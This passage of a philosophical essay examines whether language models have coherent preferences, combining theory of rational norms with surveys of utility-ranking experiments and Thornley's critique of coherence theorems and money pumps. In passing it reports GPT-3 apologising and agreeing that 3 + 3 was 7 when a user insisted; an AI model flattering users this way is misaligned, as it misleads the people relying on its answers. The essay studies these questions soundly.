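Facts about what is better could do this. If a preference for A over B is correct only when A really is better, and if "better than" is transitive, as Broome holds, then at least one preference in any cycle is incorrect. Developers could train a model to meet this standard by, for example, rewarding it for choosing the better of two medical treatments. But the standard would not help with preferences among fruits unless some fruits were better than others. It would also explain what is wrong with a cycle only as a mistake about value, and a sceptic about coherence would give the same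 explanation.

Joyce's theorem also helps less here than we might expect. Suppose there is one correct ranking of three treatments, and a model is certain that A is better than B, B is better than C, and C is better than A. Any ranking makes one or two of these claims false, so the model's inaccuracy is either 1 or 2. If it instead had a degree of belief of two-thirds in each claim, its inaccuracy would be only ⅔ if one claim is false and 1 if two are. These degrees of belief would be more accurate whatever the correct ranking was, and they would obey the laws of probability.

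But with those degrees of belief, the model would still think A is probably better than B, B probably better than C, and C probably better than A. If it always chose the treatment more likely to be better, its choices would form a cycle, even though its beliefs violated no norm. It could avoid the cycle by choosing the treatment with the higher expected value, which also depends on how much better one treatment is likely to be. So ruling out the cycle requires a principle for choosing under uncertainty, in addition to the aim of having accurate beliefs.

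Reward would not make every cycle a mistake, though it might seem a better candidate for the role of truth because fine-tuning selects a model's dispositions for the reward they bring. If each outcome had one fixed reward, a model that preferred a lower reward to a higher one would be making a mistake, and a cycle among outcomes with different rewards would contain at least one such mistake. But the raters' cycle among the three letters led to equal rewards, and a model can choose in a circle among equally rewarded outcomes without losing any reward.

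This proposal would also make the norm depend on the developers' method. Bradley and Terry's formula places every response to a prompt on a single scale. Under the method of Munos and colleagues, the model's task is to respond well to comparisons that may form a cycle. Two models could then behave identically even though only one was subject to a norm of transitivity. A constitutivist might accept this and argue that the two models' states have different functions. Someone who thinks that coherence binds every agent, whatever its origins or aims, would find it harder to accept.

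### Whether a pattern of choices is enough

For interpretationists, a model has beliefs and desires if attributing them to it explains its behaviour well enough, whatever its states are for and whatever process produced that behaviour. Lederman and Mahowald, in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, suggest judging an explanation by its accuracy, the range of situations it covers, and how easily we can derive predictions from it. Saying that an apple falls because it wants to reach the ground predicts nothing we didn't already know. "She wants coffee", by contrast, predicts that a woman will buy a cup, won't want another after drinking several, and may want one again tomorrow.

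Lederman and Mahowald apply interpretationism to a model that has read that Lu is a professor of French history. Asked about Lu, the model might answer that Lu teaches students, holds office hours and reads French. In principle, we could explain these answers by the model's training text and billions of parameters, but nobody could easily predict the next answer that way. We can predict most of the answers by supposing that the model believes Lu is a professor of French history. Lederman and Mahowald accept that a model can have beliefs and still be somewhat inconsistent. But if it gave radically inconsistent answers to every question, an interpretationist would conclude that it had no beliefs.

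This approach could give different results for preferences before and after fine-tuning. A base model continues a strawberry farmer's diary in one way and a cherry farmer's in another, so we would predict its choices better by asking who seems to be writing than by attributing one set of preferences to the model. If fine-tuning makes its answers stable across many conversations, "it prefers cherries to blueberries" becomes a useful explanation of them. An interpretationist might therefore draw the line in the same place as Hofweber and colleagues, but would do so because the model has become stable rather than because its states have acquired a new standard of correctness.

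It is an open question whether models are stable enough for this. Goldstein and Levinstein think the crucial issue is whether a model's outputs are best explained as promoting goals. They find models' behaviour in games suggestive but not decisive. The case for goals is stronger for language agents, which *AI Wellbeing* (Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini 2025) describes as language models combined with written records of their observations, plans and goals. In Smallville, a simulated town, one such agent had the goal of holding a Valentine's Day party. It invited all the residents, asked what activities they would like, and used their answers in its plans. If we ignored the goal, we would see little in common between these conversations.

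When a model behaves strangely, an interpreter may also wonder whether to look for its reasons at all. Browning and Theunissen (2026), in *The Problem of Apparently Irrational AI*, compare this to the difficulty social scientists face when they study unfamiliar cultures. They recommend a pragmatic approach that allows several kinds of explanation, and they think some behaviour is better explained in non-rational terms. Suppose a model usually picks whichever fruit the prompt mentions first. We could interpret its choices as cyclic preferences if the fruits in each pair happened to be listed in the right order, but its habit of picking the first fruit would explain them better. Reversing the order within each pair would show which explanation was right.

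If the cycle survived that test and many others, a strict constitutivist would still have to deny that it was a cycle of preferences. An interpretationist who cares about prediction could accept that it was one, as she could in Yolanda's case, but she would need another argument to show that the model ought to change its preferences.

### Whether a model can follow the requirement

A norm seems to apply only to something that could follow it. So before asking whether a language model ought to have transitive preferences, we should ask whether it could correct a cycle in its preferences itself, or whether only its developers could do so by retraining it.

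In his 2006 paper "Reasoning with Preferences?", John Broome asks how people could correct their own preferences. Much of the time, people satisfy the requirements of rationality effortlessly, through processes they are unaware of. When those processes fail, a person may be able to correct herself by reasoning. Broome distinguishes two forms of this reasoning. In one, Yolanda reasons about her preferences, notices that they form a cycle and concludes that she ought to change one. But this would give her a belief about her preferences, and she might go on preferring what she preferred before.

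The alternative is to reason with the preferences themselves. Someone who believes that it is raining and that rain will melt the snow can conclude that the snow will melt by thinking about the weather, not about her beliefs. To do the same with preferences, Yolanda would need some way of expressing them to herself. She might think "rather cherries than blueberries, and rather blueberries than strawberries, so rather cherries than strawberries", and so come to prefer cherries to strawberries.

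A language model can easily produce that sentence, but the sentence may not express a preference that affects the model's choices. If the model wrote "rather cherries than strawberries" and then chose strawberries, it would have produced the words of an inference without the result. A researcher could test this by letting the model write out its reasoning, changing the last line to favour strawberries, and checking whether the model's choice changes too.

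Fleig-Goldstein (2026), in *Meta-Reflective Capacities, Normative Commitments, and Responsible AI*, proposes a broader test for whether a system is committed to a norm or merely behaves in accordance with it. The test doesn't require us to identify a model's mental states. On his account, commitment takes a "meta-reflective capacity", which a system has if it continues to do as well as its limitations allow when those limitations change. A system that does this for only some changes has a weaker commitment than one that does it for all of them.

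Someone committed to avoiding meat, for example, will look harder for other food when that food becomes scarce. To test a model for a commitment to transitivity, we could ask it to choose consistently among three options and then among 100, when it can no longer rely on remembering each earlier choice. If it starts to write down a ranking and consult it, it has changed its method to suit the harder task. If its choices become inconsistent, it was probably conforming to the requirement only while that was easy.

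Fleig-Goldstein thinks that training by reward can produce genuine commitments. When a user told OpenAI's GPT-3 that 3 + 3 was 7, it would often apologise and agree. GPT-4 kept to the correct answer, although both models generally tended to please the user. He takes this as a sign that GPT-4 has a limited commitment to rational norms. However, some image generators would draw an elephant when asked for a room without one, apologise when someone pointed this out, and then draw another elephant, so their apologies are poor evidence of a commitment.

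One problem with this test is that it makes commitments very common. Fleig-Goldstein accepts that even a stream could have a weak commitment to flowing downhill, because it takes a new route when a rock blocks its path. He replies that such commitments differ from ours in strength and in the kinds of goals they concern. But if a stream can have a commitment, we may doubt that the test identifies what makes criticism appropriate, since we criticise Yolanda partly because she can understand the criticism.

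The test also applies to any goal. Suppose a model chose in a circle, resisted misleading prompts that might have broken the circle, and found new ways to keep to it when the task became harder. Fleig-Goldstein would have to say that the model was committed to choosing in a circle. His account can show that a system is able to hold itself to a norm, but not that the norm should be transitivity. A sceptic such as Kolodny could accept all of Fleig-Goldstein's findings and still ask what reason the model had to avoid the circle. Its developers may well have a reason to remove the circle, since they want a reliable product, but their reason doesn't give the model a reason to avoid it.

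### Training and reflection

The fact that a model's preferences came from training and not from reflection isn't enough to show that they aren't its own. People's tastes in food come from evolution, childhood meals and advertisements, among other things, and people examine them only later. If unreflective origins disqualified a preference, hardly anyone's preferences about food would be their own. Fleig-Goldstein suggests that pretraining is comparable to both the evolution of a species and the development of an individual.

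The comparison also raises a problem for extending Hofweber and colleagues' argument from belief to preference. They say that human beliefs ought to be coherent because people learn from a coherent world. But parents, friends and advertisers recommend different things, and their combined recommendations may be no more coherent than the writing in our fruit example. If learning from an incoherent source is enough to exempt a base model from norms of coherence, it ought to exempt Yolanda's tastes as well. A defender can reply that the norms depend on a state's function, not its source. The defender must then explain what function Yolanda's preferences have that a base model's dispositions lack, and why a cycle would interfere with it.

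A more relevant difference may be whether a new preference lasts. If Yolanda notices her cycle and comes to prefer cherries to strawberries, she will probably still prefer cherries tomorrow. A language model might revise its choice when a user points out the cycle, but most models don't change their parameters in response to a conversation, so the model will start the next one with the same dispositions. Hofweber and colleagues note that when developers edit or retrain a model, the change comes from outside and is not a rational response by the model.

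Worsnip's dispositional view doesn't obviously require the revision to last, and a model could be disposed to make it again in every conversation. But it would be strange to say that the model had corrected its preferences if it needed the same correction each time. Language agents are closer to Yolanda in this respect, because they keep written records. An agent could find in its files that it prefers cherries to blueberries, blueberries to strawberries, and strawberries to cherries, and delete one of the three entries. The revision would last if the agent consulted the files whenever it made a choice.

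Developers also train some models to write out intermediate steps before answering, which looks like reflection before a choice. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) reports that one such model from OpenAI solved a famous open math problem in a single attempt in May 2026, but that scientists are far from agreeing on whether these models really reason. Fleig-Goldstein suggests that written steps help because they give a model something to examine and revise. A model that writes down its three choices among fruits might detect the cycle without anyone pointing it out.

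Training produced this ability too, but that is no reason to dismiss it, since people also learn to check their reasoning from teachers who praise them for doing it well. A model has the kind of disposition Worsnip describes if written reflection regularly leads it to give up one of its preferences and it then chooses accordingly. Written steps that only justify a choice the model would have made anyway are no evidence of that disposition.

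## What experiments find when language models choose between outcomes

To find out whether models choose consistently enough to have preferences, researchers show them thousands of pairs of outcomes and check whether a single ranking fits their choices. Most of the recent experiments build on a method that Mazeika, Yin and colleagues introduced in *Utility Engineering* (2025). They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible states of the world, such as "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property", and presented them in pairs to 23 language models. They asked each model which state it would prefer and told it to reply only "A" or "B". They presented each pair in both orders and pooled the answers to estimate the probability that the model would choose one outcome over the other.

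### Fitting a ranking to noisy answers

A model may answer the same question differently on different occasions, so Mazeika and colleagues did not expect a perfect ranking. They used a random utility model, which treats the utility of each outcome as varying around an average. In their version, the utility of outcome x follows a bell-shaped normal distribution with mean μ(x) and variance σ²(x). The language model then chooses x over y with probability

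Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))),

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z.

Suppose every outcome's utility has a variance of ½, and a model chooses A over B 84% of the time and B over C 84% of the time. A's mean utility must then be 1 higher than B's, and B's must be 1 higher than C's. The formula predicts that the model will choose A over C about 98% of the time, even if nobody has asked it about that pair. Researchers can therefore fit the utilities to some pairs and test them on others, called held-out pairs. If the model usually chose C over A, no utilities would fit all three preferences, because A would need a higher mean than B, B than C, and C than A.

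Mazeika and colleagues also picked sets of three outcomes at random and calculated how likely a model's choices were to form a cycle. Random choices would form a cycle a quarter of the time, because two of the eight possible patterns of choice are cycles. For the largest models, the probability was below 1%. Models that scored higher on MMLU, a widely used test of general knowledge, produced fewer cycles and chose more decisively. The researchers concluded that coherent values emerge as models grow.

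But greater decisiveness reduces cycles all by itself. Take a model that ranks A above B above C and follows this ranking 90% of the time in each comparison. If we record one answer for each pair, we will find a cycle with probability

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 9%.

If the model follows the same ranking 99% of the time, the probability of a cycle falls to about 1%. So a model may produce fewer cycles simply because it follows its ranking more reliably, even if its earlier preferences were not cyclic.

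### What the method hides

A model that has to answer "A" or "B" cannot say that it has no preference. If it chooses each outcome half the time, it might be indifferent, have a gap in its preferences, or always pick whichever outcome comes first. Pooling results from the two orders makes these cases look the same. It can also make a preference look more robust than it is. If a model chooses X every time X comes first and 40% of the time when X comes second, the pooled figure is 70%. We would record a clear preference for X, although the model chooses Y 60% of the time when Y comes first.

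Mazeika and colleagues treat decisiveness across different framings as a sign that preferences are becoming complete. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) asked twelve models to choose between investment portfolios, each described by its expected return and risk. For models whose internal workings are public, they could read the score that the model gave to every possible next token. They use "completeness" differently, to mean the total probability that a model gives to the labels of the portfolios on offer. If a model gives 70% to "A", 29% to "B" and 1% to everything else, its completeness index is 0.99.

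This measures only whether the model answers the question, and the completeness axiom requires more than that. A model that split its probability evenly between "A" and "B" would get a perfect score even if it had no view about which portfolio was better.

Buchanan and Foster found that models almost always ranked portfolios transitively, but that moving a portfolio to a different position could change the score a model gave it. Adding a third portfolio that was worse than both of the others could change how strongly a model preferred one of the original two. These changes rarely reversed a preference unless the model was already close to indifferent, so a list of choices would usually not have revealed them. Portfolios are a fairly easy case, since a model can rank them by subtracting a penalty for risk from the expected return, and there is no such obvious formula for comparing a pet parrot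 with property rights for AIs.

### Position bias and the number of cycles

In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) objected that most experiments only ask models what they would prefer, so they made 20 models carry out whichever task they chose. In one experiment, a model picked one of two questions, most of them from Quora, and then answered it. In another, it picked one of two professional tasks from the GDPval benchmark and began work. The researchers cut the work off after 300 tokens, without telling the models beforehand.

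The models had clear and often similar preferences. They tended to choose explaining concepts and to avoid recommending products or answering questions to which an honest answer would be unwelcome. In a third experiment, they chose between a shorter and a longer version of the same task. For a given output length, they were more likely to choose the shorter version if the task was tedious, such as sorting words alphabetically, than if it was creative, such as inventing metaphors.

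On the Quora questions, more capable models had fewer cycles, with a correlation of −0.67. But some models strongly tended to choose whichever option came first, or whichever came second. On the professional tasks, when two options were otherwise equally attractive, the odds were 257 to 1 that Llama 3.3 70B would choose the first and about 40 to 1 that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would choose the second.

Position bias can produce cycles even if a model ignores the options. If the researchers randomise the order of each pair, a model that always takes the first option is in effect choosing at random, and a quarter of its triples will form cycles. Wang and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis without the models that had at least a 76% chance of choosing one position. The correlation on the Quora questions weakened slightly, to −0.60. On the professional tasks it was only −0.25, and with 13 models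 left, one that size could easily arise by chance.

Wang and colleagues still prefer the figures that include every model, because they think choices that form a cycle are incoherent whatever the cause. This is reasonable for judging whether someone could exploit the model, but less helpful for learning what the model prefers, since a habit of taking the first option isn't a set of conflicting preferences.

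### Separating noise from intransitivity

Cycles can also appear because a model applies one ranking unreliably or switches between several rankings. To distinguish these cases from real intransitivity, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, asked five models which of two wrongs was morally worse. Each wrong violated one of seven principles, such as loyalty, fairness or care for people's physical well-being, which made 21 pairs of principles. The researchers used six sets of wrongs of differing severity and presented each set in both orders, giving 60 sets of choices across the five models. They read the probability of each answer from the model's first token, then applied three tests.

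| Test | What it requires | Sets that passed, out of 60 |
|---|---|---|
| Weak utility model | A single ranking that the model follows at least half of the time for every pair | 36 |
| High certainty model | A single ranking that the model follows at least 90% of the time for every pair | 8 |
| General random utility model | A mixture of rankings, each of them transitive | 13 |

The mixture test includes the earlier rule that the frequencies of three choices in a cycle can sum to at most 2, and it adds conditions for seven options.

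A set of choices can pass one test of transitivity and fail another. Suppose a model chooses x over y, y over z and z over x 60% of the time each. No single ranking fits, but a mixture of rankings does, because the frequencies add up to 1.8, which is below the limit of 2 for a mixture. Now suppose the model always chooses x over y and y over z, but chooses x over z only half of the time. A single ranking fits, with many errors on the last pair, but a mixture doesn't, because every ranking that puts x above y and y above z also puts x above z. Failing both tests is much better evidence of intransitivity than a simple count of cycles.

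Wasson and colleagues stress how many sets failed, which is a fair concern for a system that people might consult about moral decisions. But a model choosing at random in each of the 21 pairs would pass the weak test, by fitting a single ranking, only about once in 416 attempts. Passing 36 times out of 60 therefore shows a great deal of order.

The models' rankings depend on how the researchers present the options. When they swapped the two options in each pair, the ranking or the pattern of violations changed in 26 out of 30 cases. In one of these, Grok ranked physical harm as the worst of the seven wrongs before the swap and as the second least bad after it.

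Averaging concealed failures on individual sets. When the researchers averaged each model's probabilities over all twelve of its sets, four of the five models passed both the weak test and the mixture test, including Gemini, which had not passed the mixture test on any individual set. For example, a model might always choose x over y, y over z and z over x when it sees the pairs in one order, and always make the opposite choices when it sees them in the other. Averaging the two orders gives a probability of one half for every pair, so neither cycle appears in the result.

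Some of the variation between sets may be harmless, since serious disloyalty can be worse than trivial unfairness even if trivial disloyalty isn't. Changes in a model's answer because the same two wrongs appear in a different order are harder to excuse. Mazeika and colleagues also averaged over both orders, so the low rate of cycles they found may not hold for a model's choices in either order alone.

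### Making an outcome slightly better

A model's choices among a fixed list of outcomes may be transitive but still be inconsistent with its choices about slightly different outcomes. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, tested this with 100 outcomes from Mazeika and colleagues' list. They used a language model to expand each outcome into a "ladder" of seven better and worse versions, and kept only the ladders that passed several checks. A ladder about a damaged forest, for example, could run from the loss of most of its species to a full recovery.

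When models compared two versions from the same ladder, they chose the better one 97.3% of the time on average. The models also compared each version with 30 statements from outside the ladder. If a model prefers the forest's partial recovery to some other outcome, it should also prefer the full recovery to that outcome. So as the versions improve, the model should choose them over the outside statement at least as often as before. On average, this held all the way up the ladder in only 59.5% of cases.

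This figure makes models look less coherent than they are, because a single small drop at any step of the ladder counts as a failure. If each of the six steps had an independent 92% chance of avoiding a drop, only about 61% of ladders would pass. A drop also doesn't necessarily create a cycle. If a model chooses one version of the forest over the outside statement 95% of the time and a better version 90% of the time, it fails the test even though it favours the forest in both cases.

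The test can also be too easy to pass, since a model passes if its choices don't change at all. Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning on had the highest pass rate, 80.1%. But its choices showed a statistically reliable trend from worse to better versions in only 58% of cases, the lowest share of any model in the experiment. It may therefore have passed some cases because it didn't respond to the improvements.

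Ajayi and colleagues conclude that reasoning, or writing out intermediate steps before answering, matters more than size.

| Model | Passed without reasoning | Passed with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 71.9% | 74.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |
| GLM-4.5 Hybrid | 79.5% | 70.7% |

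The results for the three GPT-5.4 models support the conclusion. The smallest model with reasoning is more consistent than the largest without it, and the middle-sized model is more consistent than the largest with or without reasoning. Outside this family, the gains from reasoning are small, and reasoning made GLM-4.5 Hybrid less consistent. The results are therefore stronger evidence that coherence does not simply grow with size than that reasoning generally improves it.

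A base version of GLM-4.5 passed only 10.1% of the time, as we would expect if a base model's task is to match text by people who disagree. The comparison with the fine-tuned version isn't quite fair, however, because the base model's score came from its exact probabilities, so even a tiny drop could make it fail.

### Ranking an outcome without working for it

In the experiments described so far, models only had to choose between outcomes. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026) tested whether models would also do better work to bring about an outcome they rank highly.

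The researchers tested seven models, including GPT-5.4 mini, DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.5, and first fitted a ranking of outcomes for each model in four domains. Three domains involved rescues, such as saving 60 giant pandas or 1,000 people of a certain religion or nationality, and the fourth involved political policies. The fitted rankings predicted an average of 94.4% of a model's choices on held-out pairs, and at least 88.9% for every model in every domain. The models also almost always ranked saving more members of a group above saving fewer. By the usual standards of this research, their preferences were very coherent.

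The models then wrote essays, grant proposal abstracts, technical incident reports, and translations from Chinese. The prompt described each task as a competition in which a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won. The two versions of the prompt differed only in that outcome, which came from either the top or the bottom third of that model's own ranking. A panel of three other language models compared the two pieces of writing without knowing which outcome was at stake.

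Zhou and Ackerman tested whether models work harder for outcomes they rank highly, which should make the pieces they write for those outcomes win more often. Those pieces won 51.2% of the time (95% confidence interval 48.7% to 53.6%), and Zhou and Ackerman did not find a reliable advantage in any of the 28 combinations of model and task.

This result could mean that the judges couldn't recognise better work or that the models had no room to improve, so Zhou and Ackerman ran several further comparisons to check.

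| Comparison | How often the first kind of prompt produced the winner |
|---|---|
| High-ranked outcome or low-ranked outcome | 51.2% |
| Appeal for maximum effort or no appeal | 76.8% |
| "You are a world-class essayist" or "You are a skilled essayist" (or the equivalent for other tasks) | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome or no outcome | 40.5% |
| High-ranked outcome or the standard prompt from the effort comparison | 48.6% |

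The models could clearly have written better essays, and the judges could detect the improvement. When both prompts promised money for a children's hospital, adding an appeal for effort made the essays about 17 words longer on average and improved their arguments. A high-ranked outcome added 0.3 words, and essays written for high-ranked outcomes were no better than those written for the standard hospital promise without the appeal.

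Larger differences in utility didn't reliably improve performance either. Even the prospect of saving 1,000 lives did not lead models to write better than they did with nothing at stake. Zhou and Ackerman repeated the essay task with reasoning switched on, in case the models needed to reason before the prize could affect their writing, and again found no effect.

The results call for some caution because the percentages leave out ties, which made up more than half of the 8,400 comparisons between high-ranked and low-ranked outcomes. Most of the low-ranked outcomes were also still good, and a person who would rather save 60 strangers than one might work just as hard to save the one. This could explain why the two kinds of prize led to equally good work, but not why neither led to better work than a competition with no prize.

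Perhaps the models didn't believe the sponsor would deliver the outcomes. You can say which outcome you prefer just by imagining it, but working for it makes sense only if you think someone might deliver it. The models wrote worse for harmful causes even after the researchers removed outright refusals, which suggests that they didn't simply ignore the stated consequences. But training may have taught them to hold back whenever a prompt mentions harm, whether or not they expect the harm to happen.

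The gap may also be limited to some kinds of behavior. Zhou and Ackerman cite an experiment by Katarina Slama and colleagues (2026) in which models' preferences predicted their advice about charitable donations and which requests they refused, but had mixed or no effects on the quality of their work. Because of the cost, Zhou and Ackerman also did not test the most advanced models of the time.

### Whether such a ranking is a preference

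These models resemble Dreier's Ann, who isn't moved to close the window. If we doubt that she wants a warmer room, should we also doubt that the models prefer the outcomes they rank highly?

A preference tends to move the agent to choose the higher-ranked option. In one sense the models meet this condition, because they pick the higher-ranked outcome whenever someone offers them the pair. But choosing an outcome, such as saving pandas, doesn't bring it about, and the models have no reason to think it will, so they are doing something closer to filling in a survey.

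If a preference is a judgment that one outcome is more desirable than another, a survey may be enough to show that a model has preferences. People have many preferences they never act on. Most of us would rather an earthquake on the other side of the world killed ten people than a thousand, although we can't do anything about it. But we would help if it were easy. It was easy for the models, which only had to write as well as they did when a prompt told them to try hard.

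Someone can prefer an outcome without having it as an end, as in the choice between a filling and an extraction. Each of Zhou and Ackerman's prompts offered a single outcome, so the models never had to favour one over another while they worked. A more direct test would have a model write two essays within a shared word limit, with a different prize for each, and measure which essay it made longer. If the model's ranking of the prizes made no difference even then, it would be hard to find any effect of the ranking outside the survey.

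An interpretationist can avoid a simple yes or no. Lederman and Mahowald judge an explanation partly by how many situations it covers. "This model prefers saving pandas to saving cobras" may predict the model's next forced choice very well, but it doesn't predict how well the model will write to save pandas. I think that, on the present evidence, the rankings are best described as a stable disposition to rate some outcomes above others, and that calling them preferences suggests a connection with action that nobody has yet found.

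Models may still have preferences. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, a model that chose to explain a concept went on to explain it, so its choice at least determined what it did next. But the prompt told it to perform whichever task it chose. The experiments don't show that a model would take further steps to get the work it prefers.

### What each position predicts

Many of these findings can't help us decide between the main positions on coherence, because sceptics and people who think coherence is a categorical norm can accept all the same results. Neither view predicts how often anyone is coherent. Ajayi and colleagues argue that coherence matters because we can't trust a system if we can't infer anything from its choices in one situation about its choices in another. A sceptic can accept that too, since it is a reason for the people who use the models to want coherence.

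The strict constitutive view doesn't predict that cycles of choice will be rare, since its defenders can deny that such choices express preferences. The view explains position bias quite well, since a model that always picks whichever option is listed first seems to have no preference between the two. It has more difficulty with a model that usually has a clear ranking but produces a few cycles that remain when the options are reordered. Wasson and colleagues' tests can identify choices that neither noise nor a mixture of rankings explains, but they can't show whether to say those choices express incoherent preferences or none.

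Zhou and Ackerman's results matter more for constitutivism, which derives the authority of coherence from agency. On Railton's account, an agent who has an end gives some weight to the means of achieving it. The models gave no detectable weight to the means of winning the outcomes they ranked highest, although their rankings were almost perfectly transitive. So a system can rank outcomes almost transitively without treating any of them as an end. If coherence binds only agents, a transitive ranking isn't enough to show that it binds these models.

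The dispositional view makes the clearest prediction, which is that a model with cyclic preferences will tend to revise one of them when they are presented together. None of these experiments tested this. The models answered each comparison in a separate prompt, so even a model that reasoned at length couldn't compare its answer with earlier ones. The GPT-5.4 models' improvement with reasoning is therefore evidence of steadier judgment, not of a disposition to repair cycles. To test for that disposition, researchers could show a model a cycle that persists when the order is changed, then offer it the same three pairs again and check whether its choices change.

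## An agent trained to leave some preferences open

Long before language models produced nearly transitive rankings, some researchers predicted that capable AI systems would become coherent. In "The Basic AI Drives" (2008), Steve Omohundro argued that a system whose preferences don't fit a utility function has "vulnerabilities" that make it lose resources without benefit. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of AI, later argued that any agent that isn't defeating its own purposes will look as if it maximises expected utility. On this view, capable AI systems will come to act as expected-utility maximisers because agents that don't can be exploited.

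Gustafsson says that agents ought to be coherent, and Korsgaard says that they must be coherent to be agents. Omohundro and Yudkowsky instead predict that something, such as training, competition or the system's own reasoning, will push capable systems towards coherence. This prediction could be false even if coherence is a genuine norm, and it could be true even if Kolodny is right that nobody has a reason to be coherent as such.

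The prediction is easiest to test on completeness, the axiom that rules out gaps in an agent's preferences. An agent with such gaps cannot be an expected-utility maximiser, even if its choices never form a cycle.

### What the theorems assume

People who make this prediction often say that "coherence theorems" support it. Elliott Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, replies that no theorem says what they need. It would have to say that any agent who can't be represented as maximising expected utility is liable to pursue a dominated strategy, meaning one that is worse than some available alternative in a way the agent cares about and better in no way. He goes through the theorems that people usually cite, including these three:

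| Theorem | What it establishes | Why it falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem | Preferences satisfy the four axioms if and only if they maximise expected utility | It doesn't mention losses |
| The Dutch book theorem | Someone can induce you to accept bets that guarantee a loss if and only if your degrees of belief break the laws of probability | It constrains beliefs, not preferences |
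| The complete class theorem | No other policy does better in some circumstances and worse in none if and only if yours maximises expected utility for some suitable probabilities | It assumes complete and transitive preferences |

Omohundro tried to show that any agent without vulnerabilities maximizes expected utility. According to Thornley, Omohundro overlooked completeness, and so assumed that preferences without cycles must form a single ranking.

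Several commenters objected that Thornley's title was misleading, since the theorems he lists are obviously about coherence in some sense. One compared it to claiming that there are no impossibility theorems about voting because their assumptions don't always hold. Thornley answered that people could use the phrase "coherence theorem" as they liked, but the prediction would still rely on a theorem that doesn't exist.

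A more substantial complaint was that Thornley had attacked a position nobody holds, since the people he quotes would not be troubled if a powerful AI departed from expected utility in some tiny matter that never comes up. Thornley replied that he was denying a much weaker claim, that every agent departing from expected utility would pursue a dominated strategy in at least one possible situation. If he is right, some agents with gaps in their preferences are safe from exploitation in principle, not just by luck.

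### The small-improvement test

Thornley's example of a gap involves a Fabergé egg (A) and a long-lost wedding album (B). Suppose the agent prefers neither to the other. We can then add a dollar to the egg and offer the agent a choice between "A plus 1" and B.

As with the jobs in Leeds and Lisbon, if the agent were indifferent between A and B, improving A to A plus 1 would make it prefer A plus 1 to B. If it prefers A plus 1 to A but still has no preference between A plus 1 and B, it has a gap between A and B.

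No single utility function can represent these attitudes. To represent the lack of preference in both comparisons with the album, A and A plus 1 would each need the same utility as B. They would then have the same utility as each other, although the agent prefers A plus 1. Two functions together can do it, however:

| | A (egg) | A plus 1 | B (album) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Function favouring the egg | 10 | 11 | 5 |
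| Function favouring the album | 5 | 6 | 10 |

Suppose the agent prefers one thing to another only when both functions rank it higher. It then prefers A plus 1 to A, but has no preference between either of them and B.

### Trades that seem to exploit a gap

Thornley takes his main money pump from Gustafsson, who credits it to the philosopher Ruth Chang. In the egg and album case, the agent has the egg and a dollar, and knows that a trader will offer the album for both and then offer the egg for the album. The agent doesn't prefer the egg and the dollar to the album, or the album to the egg alone, so it may accept each trade. If it accepts both, it ends up with the egg but without the dollar.

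Mr. S. paid at each step for a post he preferred. The agent with a gap has no preference for either trade, so it could refuse one or both without going against anything it wants. The sequence therefore shows only that an agent with a gap can end up with a loss, not that it has to.

Thornley proposes that the agent avoid the loss by never choosing an option that is worse, by its own preferences, than one it has already turned down. Once the agent has given up A plus 1 for the album, it may not accept the plain egg, so it keeps the album. It doesn't prefer the egg to the album, so it has no reason to regret keeping the album.

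Thornley argues that the policy never requires the agent to act against its preferences, even in longer sequences, provided that the agent's strict preferences are transitive, it knows which offers are coming, and it can use backward induction. Suppose the agent turned down X and must now choose between Y and Z. If both were worse than X, the agent would have foreseen this and taken X, so at least one is not worse. Suppose Y is worse than X, so the policy requires the agent to take Z. This would go against its preferences only if it preferred Y to Z. But it prefers X to Y, so by transitivity it would also prefer X to Z, and both options would be worse than X, which has already been ruled out.

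Here the policy improves on resolute choice, which Gustafsson rejected. A resolute Mr. S. had to refuse a post he preferred to the one he held in order to keep to his plan, whereas Thornley's agent only has to make a choice that its preferences leave open.

Gustafsson still thinks that incomplete preferences are irrational. He holds that whether a choice is rational depends only on what lies ahead of it, so having turned down A plus 1 can't make it irrational to swap the album for the egg. But making both trades is irrational, because the agent ends up worse off than it needed to be. Gustafsson assumes that any irrational sequence contains at least one irrational choice, so he infers that the first trade must be the mistake and that an agent should keep A plus 1 whenever the alternative leads to a choice between A and B. He uses this requirement to build a second pump, in which an agent with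 gaps in its preferences is forced to take a loss.

A commenter on Thornley's post found the requirement implausible. Suppose you have no preference between apples and bananas. You can take a good banana now, or move on to a choice between an apple and a slightly worse banana. By Gustafsson's reasoning, you should take the good banana, because you might later pick the worse one. But you could move on and take the apple, which is no worse than either banana. The commenter suspects that the requirement seems attractive because we think of a gap as a tie, which even a small risk should break.

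Sami Petersen disagrees with Gustafsson and, in "Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences" (2023), formally defends the claim that agents with gaps in their preferences can avoid such losses. They disagree about whether a rational choice may depend on the past. For the prediction about AI to hold, though, Gustafsson's principle would have to describe how advanced systems actually choose. Thornley points out that it would be false of any system that followed his policy, whether or not Gustafsson is right about rationality.

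### Where the policy runs into trouble

Avoiding a loss is easier than taking every opportunity to gain. Suppose the agent holds the plain egg, and the trader will offer the album for the egg, then the egg plus a dollar for the album. John Wentworth suggested that an agent with gaps in its preferences should trade only for things it strictly prefers. Such an agent refuses the album, keeps the egg and never gets the dollar. Thornley counts this against Wentworth's rule, but his own policy, as he words it, also allows the agent to keep the egg, because the agent hasn't turned anything down when the trader makes the first offer.

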